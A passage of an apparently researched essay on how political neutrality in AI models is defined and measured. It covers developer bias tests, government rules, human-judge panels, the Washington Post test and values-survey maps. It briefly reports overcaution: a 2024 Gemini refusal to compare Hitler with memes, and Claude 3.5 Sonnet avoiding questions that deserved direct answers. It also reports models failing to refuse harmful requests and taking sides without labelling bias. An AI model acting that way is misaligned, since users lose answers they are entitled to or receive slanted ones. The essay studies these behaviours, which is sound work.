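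A model can truthfully report that more than 3,500 American economists signed a 2019 statement in favour of a carbon tax, and this may be useful to a reader. But their recommendation depends on moral premises that their training does not qualify them to settle for everyone else. An answer that separates the evidence from those premises would give economists' estimates of the tax's effects, with their uncertainty, and then explain which values lead people to opposite conclusions.

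Separating the two parts doesn't remove every political choice. Someone must still decide whether to mention petrol prices before flood damage, and whether to count damage in other countries. Specialists could confirm every sentence of an answer that described only the costs.

### Experts with similar politics

In a 2009 Pew survey of the same American scientific association, 55% of members identified as Democrats and 6% as Republicans. Critics of the standard infer that expert consensus may reflect the politics of one party. This lean could affect which topics researchers study, how they word their questions and how readily they accept results that suit their politics.

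Defenders reply that a scientist's vote does not change a thermometer reading, and that critics can check published data. They can also point to cases where experts reject policies popular on their own side. In a 2012 University of Chicago poll of prominent American economists, 2% agreed that local limits on rent increases had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 81% disagreed. A model that follows the experts will therefore sometimes give the answer conservatives prefer.

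This defence works better in some fields than in others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research showing that expert judgement is most reliable where events follow regular patterns and practitioners soon learn whether they were right. Expert judgement tends to fail in long-range political prediction, where neither condition holds and a shared political assumption can persist for years.

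Brexit illustrates the difference. Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?* accuses the BBC of false equivalence because its campaign coverage implied that both sides had sound economic arguments, when most economists expected leaving the European Union to harm the economy. Viewers should have heard about that agreement. But not every official forecast deserved equal confidence: the British Treasury predicted an immediate recession after a vote to leave, and none came. A forecast of lower incomes also didn't settle how to vote, since some people were willing to accept lower incomes in exchange for national control over laws and immigration.

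### Youth gender medicine in three countries

Expert bodies in different countries can also give different advice based on much the same research. Doctors have offered puberty blockers, which pause physical development, to adolescents with gender dysphoria, or distress about the mismatch between their sex and their gender identity.

In England, the Cass Review, an independent inquiry led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass, reported in 2024 that the evidence on puberty blockers for gender dysphoria was weak. NHS England had already stopped prescribing them routinely for this purpose, restricting them to research. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare concluded in 2022 that the risks of blockers and hormones probably outweighed the benefits for most patients under 18, and advised doctors to use them only in research or exceptional cases.

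American medical societies took a more favourable view. In its 2017 guideline, the Endocrine Society suggested blockers for adolescents who meet the diagnostic criteria and want treatment. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for such care in 2023, while ordering a systematic review of the research. In 2025 the federal health department under the Trump administration published a review much closer to the European position, and the Academy responded that the review misrepresented the medical consensus. An evaluator using "the American consensus" would first have to choose between a professional society and a government department.

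Part of this disagreement is about values. The Endocrine Society graded its own advice on blockers as a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence, so it did not claim the certainty that Cass found missing. Guideline writers commonly grade the evidence and the recommendation separately, because the recommendation also reflects how they weigh possible outcomes. On the same weak evidence, someone who most fears that a teenager will go through an unwanted puberty may favour treatment, while someone who most fears that a patient will regret a lasting change may advise waiting.

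Defenders and critics of treatment also disagree about the facts. Defenders give more weight to observational studies and clinical experience, and point out that a blinded trial is hardly possible when patients can see whether puberty has continued. Critics reply that this difficulty doesn't make the existing studies stronger.

When national authorities disagree about a drug, a model should describe the uncertain evidence in the same way to users in Stockholm and Boston, because the drug's effect on bone density doesn't depend on the patient's nationality. It should also say which bodies recommend what, and give the dates, since disagreement among experts is itself a fact to report accurately. Following the user's national authority makes sense for questions about what a clinic will prescribe, which does differ between the two cities.

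### Expert norms as a flowchart

Several of these ideas appear in a test that Goldfarb and colleagues built at Forum AI, a company that develops such evaluations. They interviewed senior figures from fields such as journalism, law, economics and intelligence, showed them AI-generated answers and asked them to explain their judgments. The experts converged on a flowchart that sorts the user's prompt by type and then applies rules for that type, because an answer that is neutral for one request may not be for another.

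The rules for answering a request about climate depend on what the user asks. If the user wants a speech against a carbon tax, writing a one-sided speech is neutral and refusing is a failure. If the user asks whether the country should adopt the tax, the model must present the competing views without steering. Whether humans are warming the planet is a factual question, and treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equals counts as a fault. If a question contains a false premise, the model must correct it without overcorrecting. Each answer either passes as "approximately neutral" or fails, and a further flowchart labels the failures as leaning left, right or neither in American terms.

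Two other experts then applied the rules independently to about 160 pairs of prompts and answers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on neutrality was 0.72, above the paper's threshold of 0.67, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.83 extends below that threshold. Agreement on the direction of lean was 0.65, just below the threshold. An automated judge, a language model applying the same rules, had an F1 score of 0.86 against the final human verdicts on neutrality. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.

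These figures show that different people can apply the rules in much the same way, which could be true even if the rules were wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have set other targets, and that forcing every case into one label hides reasonable disagreement. They also report that judges built on expert rules did much better than judges that AI coding agents designed without those rules. They tested this only on the quality of cited sources, so it is still unknown whether expert rules give the same advantage in judging neutrality.

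The test also depends on two kinds of expertise that the same person may not have. An experienced editor may know how to present a dispute fairly, including opponents' moral views, but not whether the evidence on a drug is strong, which a pharmacologist may know. The flowchart captures the editor's skill, but its ban on false equivalence requires the pharmacologist's knowledge, and Forum AI had not yet finished validating its separate check of factual accuracy. If the automated judge is wrong about which claims the evidence supports, it could penalise an accurate answer for being one-sided.

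One of the paper's co-authors, the political scientist Andrew Hall, had earlier urged caution about expert authority. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, he wrote that models should say so when the evidence is overwhelming, and recalled that Gemini declined in 2024 to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes. But he called it "enormously difficult" to decide which questions are settled, and warned against an "'expert'-driven monoculture" in what counts as evidence. He wanted outside auditors to check whether companies clearly explain how their models make these decisions, but not to impose a single method.

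### Judging two encyclopedias

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* uses human experts for a narrower task. The researchers collected 1,394 pairs of articles about people who served in national governments between 2016 and 2023. Political scientists had already scored these politicians' parties on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. Four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) then rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), using a definition based on Wikipedia's neutrality rule.

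On average across the four judges, 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia articles indicated bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. All four judges, including Grok, the model that wrote Grokipedia, rated it less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia's articles slightly favoured politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration. The parties' positions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's.

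The judges agreed on the ranking but set different thresholds for neutrality. DeepSeek rated 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the 39% figure depends heavily on which judges the researchers picked. The researchers did not compare the ratings with human ones. To check whether using Wikipedia's definition of neutrality had favoured Wikipedia, they removed the definition from the prompt for 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This is reassuring about the wording of the prompt, but language models typically learn from large amounts of Wikipedia text, so they may already have absorbed its idea of a neutral article.

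The paired design also addresses the risk of mistaking accuracy for hostility. An unflattering article about a minister convicted of fraud may simply be accurate, but a judge who looks only at tone could rate it as hostile. Because both encyclopedias describe the same minister, the difference between their ratings cannot come from the minister's record. It can come from what each article includes, how it is worded and whether its facts are right. Someone who knows the politics of the minister's country would have to read both articles to find out which is closer to the truth.

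## The reference points that developers and governments use

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test of how models treat political requests. These tests depend on a reference point because someone has to choose the topics and write the opposing sides. Both companies relied mainly on American politics to do this.

### OpenAI's bias evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI took topics such as immigration and energy independence from the platforms of the major US parties, and added cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. It wrote five questions for each topic, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one asks why the military isn't protecting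 a country that is "being invaded".

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several legitimate views exist, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

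These scores measure the amount of bias but not its direction. OpenAI does report that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones. The models may be easier to pull to the left, or OpenAI may have written more provocative liberal prompts. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence on whether the two sets of prompts are equally far from some centre.

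OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, almost 1% of the political ones could show signs of bias under this estimate.

The test began with US English. OpenAI says early results show the same main forms of bias across regions, and takes this as a sign that its framework "generalizes globally", but it gives no figures for those regions. The claim is plausible for the five faults, since a model can push its own opinions in Tamil as easily as in English, but much less plausible for the topics and slants. For example, India reserves a share of public jobs for disadvantaged castes, and a model could pass all 500 prompts while presenting only one side of the dispute over these quotas. A grader would have to know which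 views on the quotas are legitimate in India to notice the bias.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. Anthropic asks a model for help with the same contested topic from two opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covers nine types of task, including persuasive essays, jokes and reviews of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers in each pair match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

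Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. A model can score highly without balancing each answer, because two equally one-sided essays can make an even-handed pair. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses, which was still the highest rate Anthropic reports for any model.

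Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation), but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It found that these instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's score may not reflect how ChatGPT behaves.

Anthropic used its own model to grade both its models and their competitors, so it checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the two models differed. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex or one side's case was clearly less persuasive. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, which had the lowest score in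 the comparison, so its score depends most on the choice of grader.

Anthropic states that its assessment focused mainly on current US political discourse, did not cover other countries and did not anticipate future changes in political debate. Claude's training also reflects the American centre, since one trait Anthropic trained into the model is to answer so that nobody could identify it as "conservative" or "liberal". Those labels are opposites in the United States, but Australia's main conservative party is the Liberal Party.

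The company also weighted every topic equally, though it suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. Suppose a model scores 100% on 140 topics and 40% on ten topics about immigration, for an average of 96%. If immigration made up 30% of voters' concerns in a country, the weighted score would be 82%. The weights would also have to change over time, because those that suited Hungary during the 2015 refugee crisis would not suit it in a recession.

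### Adapting a model to a country

Anthropic used the same method again in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company also planned a banner to direct Brazilian users to election information, and it tested whether Claude searches the web when people ask about elections around the world. These steps may help people find voting information, but they do not test whether Claude treats Brazil's Workers' Party and its opponents alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes another test of political even-handedness and says the model performs much like its predecessors on bias and integrity.

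OpenAI's published policy limits how far its products may adapt to a country. The *Model Spec* (October 2025), its rulebook for model behaviour, does not allow localisation to override any principle above the level of a "guideline", except where the law requires it. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies this to political content. In ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

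OpenAI is testing a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum. Its policy works well for a question about when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, because the date is the same everywhere. The policy is harder to apply when a student asks whether Estonian schools should teach in Russian. Estonians disagree about this, but the dispute has no close American counterpart, so the American topic list offers no balance to preserve. If OpenAI takes the balance from Estonia's parties or public, it is using a national reference point. Estonians could reasonably expect it to identify any other source it used.

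### Writing a prompt pair for eight parties

A test of even-handedness requires someone to decide who the opponents are. This is fairly easy in a country with two large parties, but Sweden had eight parties in parliament after its 2022 election, so an evaluator adapting Anthropic's healthcare example there would have to pick two of them.

The Social Democrats, with 30.3% of the vote, are an obvious choice. The Moderates, whose leader was the main rival for prime minister, won 19.1%, but the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, won more, 20.5%. Pairing the Social Democrats with either party leaves out parties that together won about half the vote.

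The choice can determine the result. Suppose a model gives the Sweden Democrats worse help than any other party and treats the other seven alike:

| Parties in the test | Even-handed pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats and Moderates | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Social Democrats and Sweden Democrats | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Every possible pair of the eight parties | 21 of 28 | 75% |

An automated grader could handle all 28 pairings, although a test the size of Anthropic's would grow from 1,350 prompt pairs to 37,800. Averaging the scores across pairings would give every party equal weight. Ten of the 28 pairings would involve only the five parties that each won less than 7% of the vote, while just one would compare the two largest parties. Weighting by votes would fix this but make the score less sensitive to poor treatment of a small party, so neither weighting is more even-handed than the other.

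Asking for one essay in favour of new nuclear reactors and another against would let the evaluator avoid parties, but it could miss positions that parties actually hold. In 2022 Sweden's Centre Party was willing to allow new reactors but opposed state subsidies for them. Neither prompt covers that position, so a model could write two excellent essays and still be unable to explain the party's view. A second pair about subsidies would help, but only someone who knew Swedish politics would think of adding it. The evaluator also couldn't use the same two camps for every topic, because the Centre Party was closer to the right on labour law and to the left on immigration.

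The evaluator also has to decide how wide a range of views to include. An American test would naturally have a pair on banning abortion, but none of the eight Swedish parties campaigned for a ban in 2022. A user in Stockholm who wants an essay against abortion should still get a good one. If the same user asks what Swedish parties disagree about, an answer that gives half its space to a ban would mislead them.

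Some pairs of prompts also need expert consensus as a reference point. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. Suppose one prompt asks for research showing that limits on rent increases have improved the supply of affordable housing, and the other for research showing that they have reduced it. The Chicago poll of economists suggests that an accurate model will find a stronger case for the second claim. Penalising that difference would reward false balance, even though Anthropic also asks Claude to be factually accurate.

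### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that no test can establish full neutrality. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer in a particular case. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it.

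Four of these apply to a single answer. A model can refuse, avoid the question by offering related information, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to a model's behaviour as a whole: uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality (both described earlier), and openness about the model's biases. The last, "neutrality through diversity", applies to the whole market, where users could choose among models with different slants.

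Each approach leaves some choice of reference point to the developer. Presenting all reasonable views requires a rule for what is reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls left the term vague on purpose. They define diversity across the market as enough variation among the models' answers, but variation does not depend on where the answers are centred. On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), three models at 0, 3 and 6 vary exactly as much as three at 4, 7 and 10. In a country with a median of 3, the first group surrounds the median voter, while every model in the second group is to that voter's right.

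Fisher and colleagues also tested how models behave, using a set of questions centred on the United States. They decided in advance which kind of response each question deserved, and they describe these choices as subjective. The models, all of them now old, handled the questions differently:

- GPT-4o was closest to the desired behaviour. It presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political opinion questions, refused every harmful request and answered 88.6% of the voting questions directly.
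- Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. On statements drawn from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time, where the researchers wanted a direct answer.
- Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling its bias on 8.1% of the political opinion questions and 20.8% of those about universal rights. It failed to refuse 30% of the harmful requests.
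- DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling its bias on 20.8% of the political opinion questions and failed to refuse 83% of the harmful requests.

GPT-4o also labelled the responses, including its own. Two people checked 15 responses from each dataset, and the agreement rate was 75%, so small differences between models mean little.

The results on the rights questions depend heavily on the researchers' choice of reference point. They treated the Universal Declaration as settled, so they counted Claude's presentation of several viewpoints as a departure from the ideal. Yet Article 18 of the declaration includes the freedom to change one's religion, and some countries still punish doing so as a crime. A model that defends this freedom without qualification is neutral relative to the declaration but not relative to the range of opinion in those countries. Many people would still prefer the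 declaration's answer because they think the freedom is right, not because they think it is politically central.

### How governments define neutrality

The US government has defined neutrality for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires these models to be truthful, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). On 11 December, White House budget director Russell Vought issued guidance for implementing the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the guidance to its contracts.

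China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The two governments' requirements differ in what they cover as well as in their content:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Language models that federal agencies buy, except for national security systems | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
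| Positive standard | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values |
| Excluded content | Responses manipulated in favour of ideological dogmas | Content that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity, among other things |
| Main sanction | Loss of the contract, with the vendor paying decommissioning costs | Penalties under Chinese law, including suspension of the service |

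The US order defines neutrality largely by what a developer must leave out, without locating a political centre. Its only named example of what to leave out is DEI, a set of ideas associated with the American left. Its opening section lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Suppose a user asks whether American employers discriminate by race. A truthful answer would mention experiments in which CVs with white-sounding names received more callbacks than otherwise similar CVs with Black-sounding names. An official might read this as accurate evidence or as dogma, and the order provides no test for deciding.

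The order is also narrower than its title suggests. It prohibits developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so it does not clearly cover an accidental lean from training text. It allows an intentional judgment if the user prompted it or can readily see it, and it lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results. A developer could therefore comply with a model that has a declared slant, and such disclosure resembles the transparency that Fisher and colleagues recommend.

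Vought's memo gives agencies some ways to look for bias but sets no passing score. Agencies may ask developers for the results of bias tests, such as tests using prompt pairs on political topics. They may also ask whether a developer trained the model abroad or changed it to comply with a foreign government's rules. Vought writes that comparisons across languages will sometimes be necessary, but does not say whether a model's answers in Spanish should be neutral by the standards of Mexico, Spain or Spanish-speaking Americans. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

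In China, the reference point is closer to the government's own position. A model that gave equal space to arguments for and against Taiwan's independence would be even-handed by Anthropic's method, but its provider would risk breaking China's ban on undermining national unity. A single answer to such a question is unlikely to satisfy both governments. The Chinese rules apply directly only to services in China, but Chinese state media can influence models elsewhere by appearing in their training text.

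### For and against the US axis

The leading American developers have practical reasons to start with US politics. The United States is their home market, and they can lose contracts if its politicians complain. When Anthropic published its even-handedness results in November 2025, Fortune (2025) placed the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". The federal rules now also give developers a legal reason to produce evidence that American officials will accept.

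American data are also plentiful. Developers can take topics from detailed party platforms, compare models' answers with decades of surveys, and recruit American raters to judge those answers. The two-party system makes prompt pairs easier to write and the results easier to explain. A shared American test lets researchers compare models from different companies, which would be difficult if each company chose its own set of countries.

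For an American federal agency, the US axis is a reasonable choice, because the agency serves people who live with the results of American elections. A chatbot in Brazil or Indonesia serves people who live with the results of other elections, which is a reason not to use the US axis there. A score of 95% on American topics is evidence about how a model treats Democrats and Republicans, but it may be weak evidence about how the model treats religious parties in Indonesia. Finding out how weak would require testing the model on those parties.

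A test built from disagreements between the two American parties will also miss anything on which those parties agree. Both accept that citizens may own handguns, though they disagree about the restrictions. A model's answers could treat both parties' proposals impartially and still assume that citizens may own handguns. The test could not detect that assumption, though a British user would notice it.

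The federal requirements are a poor reason to keep this reference point for every user. They cover what agencies buy, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. A later administration could also object to different dogmas. If a developer retrained its worldwide model each time, it would change the model's answers for people who had no vote in the American election.

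Defenders can argue that a limited test is better than none, and that others can adapt it. Anthropic has published its dataset and grading instructions, so researchers in Brazil could keep the procedure and replace the topics, the opposing sides and the weights. Fisher and colleagues propose publishing the results as a "political nutrition label", with separate labels for different countries and languages. A developer could then report that a model is even-handed on American healthcare but not on Brazilian land reform, instead of averaging the two into one global score.

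## Comparing models with public opinion and human judges

OpenAI and Anthropic used language models to grade the answers in their bias tests. Researchers can also ask a panel of readers whether a model's answers favour one side, which makes the readers' sense of balance the reference point. Or they can put the same survey questions to the model and the public and measure how much their answers differ.

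### Ten thousand American judges

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to judge the answers. The questions included whether the United States should enact additional tariffs on foreign goods and whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is (Shibu, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, 2025). Others concerned school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

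The judges compared pairs of anonymised answers, so their opinion of Elon Musk could not affect how they judged Grok. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. From these judgments the researchers calculated an average slant for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and the judges saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21. The topic counts are useful because opposite slants cancel out in an average.

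Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans perceived a left slant in the answers of all eight companies' models, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and those from Musk's company xAI had the second largest. The results for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Free Systems reports that when the researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, Grok came out as the most left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models.

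The agreement between the parties is good evidence that the judges were not just reporting how far the answers were from their own opinions. If they had been, Democrats should have found left-leaning answers neutral. But Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, so the size of the score depends on who is on the panel. If Republicans give a model −0.3 and Democrats give it −0.1, an evenly split panel produces a score of −0.2, and a panel that is three-quarters Democratic produces −0.15 for the same answers.

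The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Judges perceived less slant in them, Republicans especially, and rated their quality higher. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and judges saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model with the neutrality instruction presented strong arguments for both sides. A single instruction can remove much of the perceived slant, though some of the improvement may come from a more cautious tone.

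Perceived slant is also different from inaccuracy. The researchers reduced the risk of confusing the two by mostly choosing questions that depend on values, but the tariff question also depends heavily on facts. Economists broadly agree that tariffs raise prices for consumers. An answer that said so might look slanted to a supporter of the 2025 tariffs and still be correct. Hall accepts that facts or principles may sometimes need to outweigh users' perceptions.

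Panels this large are too expensive to run regularly, and language models cannot yet replace them. When the researchers asked models to grade the same answers, their grades often differed from the human judges' grades. Anthropic's automated grader has a different task, so this result does not invalidate it, but a good score from it doesn't show that the public will find a model neutral.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

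In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same group's questions to six newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the method. The Post told each model to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and switched off personalisation. Instead of a panel, a reporter read the answers and marked whether each one contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Business Today gives the full breakdown for four companies' models:

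| Model | Only left | Both | Only right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya did so in 50% of its answers, although the social media company Gab promotes it as conservative.

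Subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share gives 7 points for both Grok and Gemini. By that measure they lean equally, but Gemini nearly always presented two sides, while Grok usually presented only one, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's. A user who asks Grok a single question is therefore likely to get a one-sided answer, whatever the balance across all 30 questions.

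The Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model code the repeated answers. The model's codes matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. These checks make it unlikely that the results came from chance or careless coding by the reporter. They don't show whether 30 words are enough for a model to present two sides. Anthropic objected that most people do not use its products this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

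A critic of the test reran it on two of the models, using newer language models to score the answers. With the Post's own instructions the results were similar to the Post's. The share of answers containing only left-leaning arguments then fell as the critic removed the restrictions:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
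| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row excludes any question on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Few Republicans support that, so a model that argues only against conquest is not taking the Democrats' side. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquest, and that answer counts as balanced under the Post's method.

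The rerun shows that the restrictions and the choice of questions caused most of the one-sidedness, but some of the lean remained. Under a stricter scoring rule, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed some preference for the left-leaning side, compared with about 30% of Claude's. The Post's defenders can also point out that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked for longer answers and still found a left slant. A very short answer may be a reasonable test of which argument a model puts first, but it is a poor test of whether the model would mention the other side when it has room.

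The Decoder raises a different objection, that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. If so, rewarding a model for including them would reward false balance. The objection applies to a few of the questions at most and would not excuse one-sided answers on taxes or the minimum wage.

The Post's coding also does not measure how far an answer is from the median voter. It counts two GPT-5.5 answers as left-leaning, one against the death penalty and one for replacing the electoral college with a popular vote for president. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so the first answer was to the left of the public. But 63% of Americans favoured a popular vote in a 2024 Pew survey, so the second matched majority opinion.

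### What judges in another country might say

Both studies asked about American disputes, and readers elsewhere could judge the same answers differently. Every member state of the European Union has abolished the death penalty, and the largest German parties all oppose it. Germans judging the answers might see the Alibaba model's case for abolition as common ground. They might object more to the Google model's answer, which concluded that there was no widespread consensus and that "states remain divided". That conclusion is accurate about American states but would mislead a reader asking about Germany.

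The questions would have to change as well. A German panel could judge answers about a speed limit on motorways or the constitutional limit on government borrowing, neither of which is on the American list. The researchers would also need a new way to ask about direction, because Germany has more than two large parties and no equivalent of "towards the Democrats". They could ask which parties' voters would be happiest with an answer.

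Westwood, Grimmer and Hall say their method can be used with any population, but nobody appears to have published a comparable study with judges from another country. The most informative study would show the same answers to panels in two countries. If Americans and Germans both found an answer on immigration slanted to the left, the cause would probably be the answer itself. If only the Americans did, the cause would be the panels' different reference points, and one rewrite would be unlikely to satisfy both panels.

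### From survey answers to a map

Public opinion surveys already exist for most countries, so researchers can compare a model with many national publics without recruiting new judges. The World Values Survey has covered more than 100 countries since 1981. Its best-known product is the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses ten measures to place countries on two dimensions. The measures cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, abortion, homosexuality, and priorities for the country and for raising children.

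To make the map, researchers convert each person's answers into numbers, then use principal component analysis to find two weighted sums of those numbers that preserve as much of the variation between people as possible. One sum separates traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, from secular ones. The other separates "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, from "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

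A model can go on the same map as if it were one more respondent. Researchers put the ten questions to it, apply the same weights to its answers and plot the result. The gap between the model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs*, did this for three OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. The models are now old, but the figures show how much the reference point matters:

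| Country | Distance from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Finland | 0.36 |
| Germany | 0.50 |
| Netherlands | 0.54 |
| South Korea | 2.23 |
| Ghana | 3.91 |
| Jordan | 4.24 |

Based on the same ten answers, GPT-4 was almost twelve times as far from the average Jordanian as from the average Finn. A Finnish evaluator could reasonably have called the model close to the national centre, while a Jordanian evaluator could have called it extreme. These distances are only partly political. None of the ten measures deals with taxes or welfare, so a model could have the same position as Finland on this map and still disagree with most Finns about their country's budget.

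Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", which makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-4's answers may reflect its usual opinions or its estimate of what an average person would say. If they were estimates, their resemblance to Finland's answers suggests they were inaccurate, since most people live in much more religious countries.

They then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. GPT-4's mean distance from the countries fell from 2.53 to 1.52, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.24 to 1.52. But for more than a fifth of the countries, the instruction brought GPT-4 no closer, and its distance from South Korea grew from 2.23 to 2.58. A developer who used such instructions to match each national public would therefore need to check the result for each country.

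### Twenty-five models in 2026

The Economist put the survey to 25 recent models and published the results in July 2026. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that all but one fell in the half of the map that favours self-expression. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash went further towards self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country. No model was close to the countries of Latin America or Africa.

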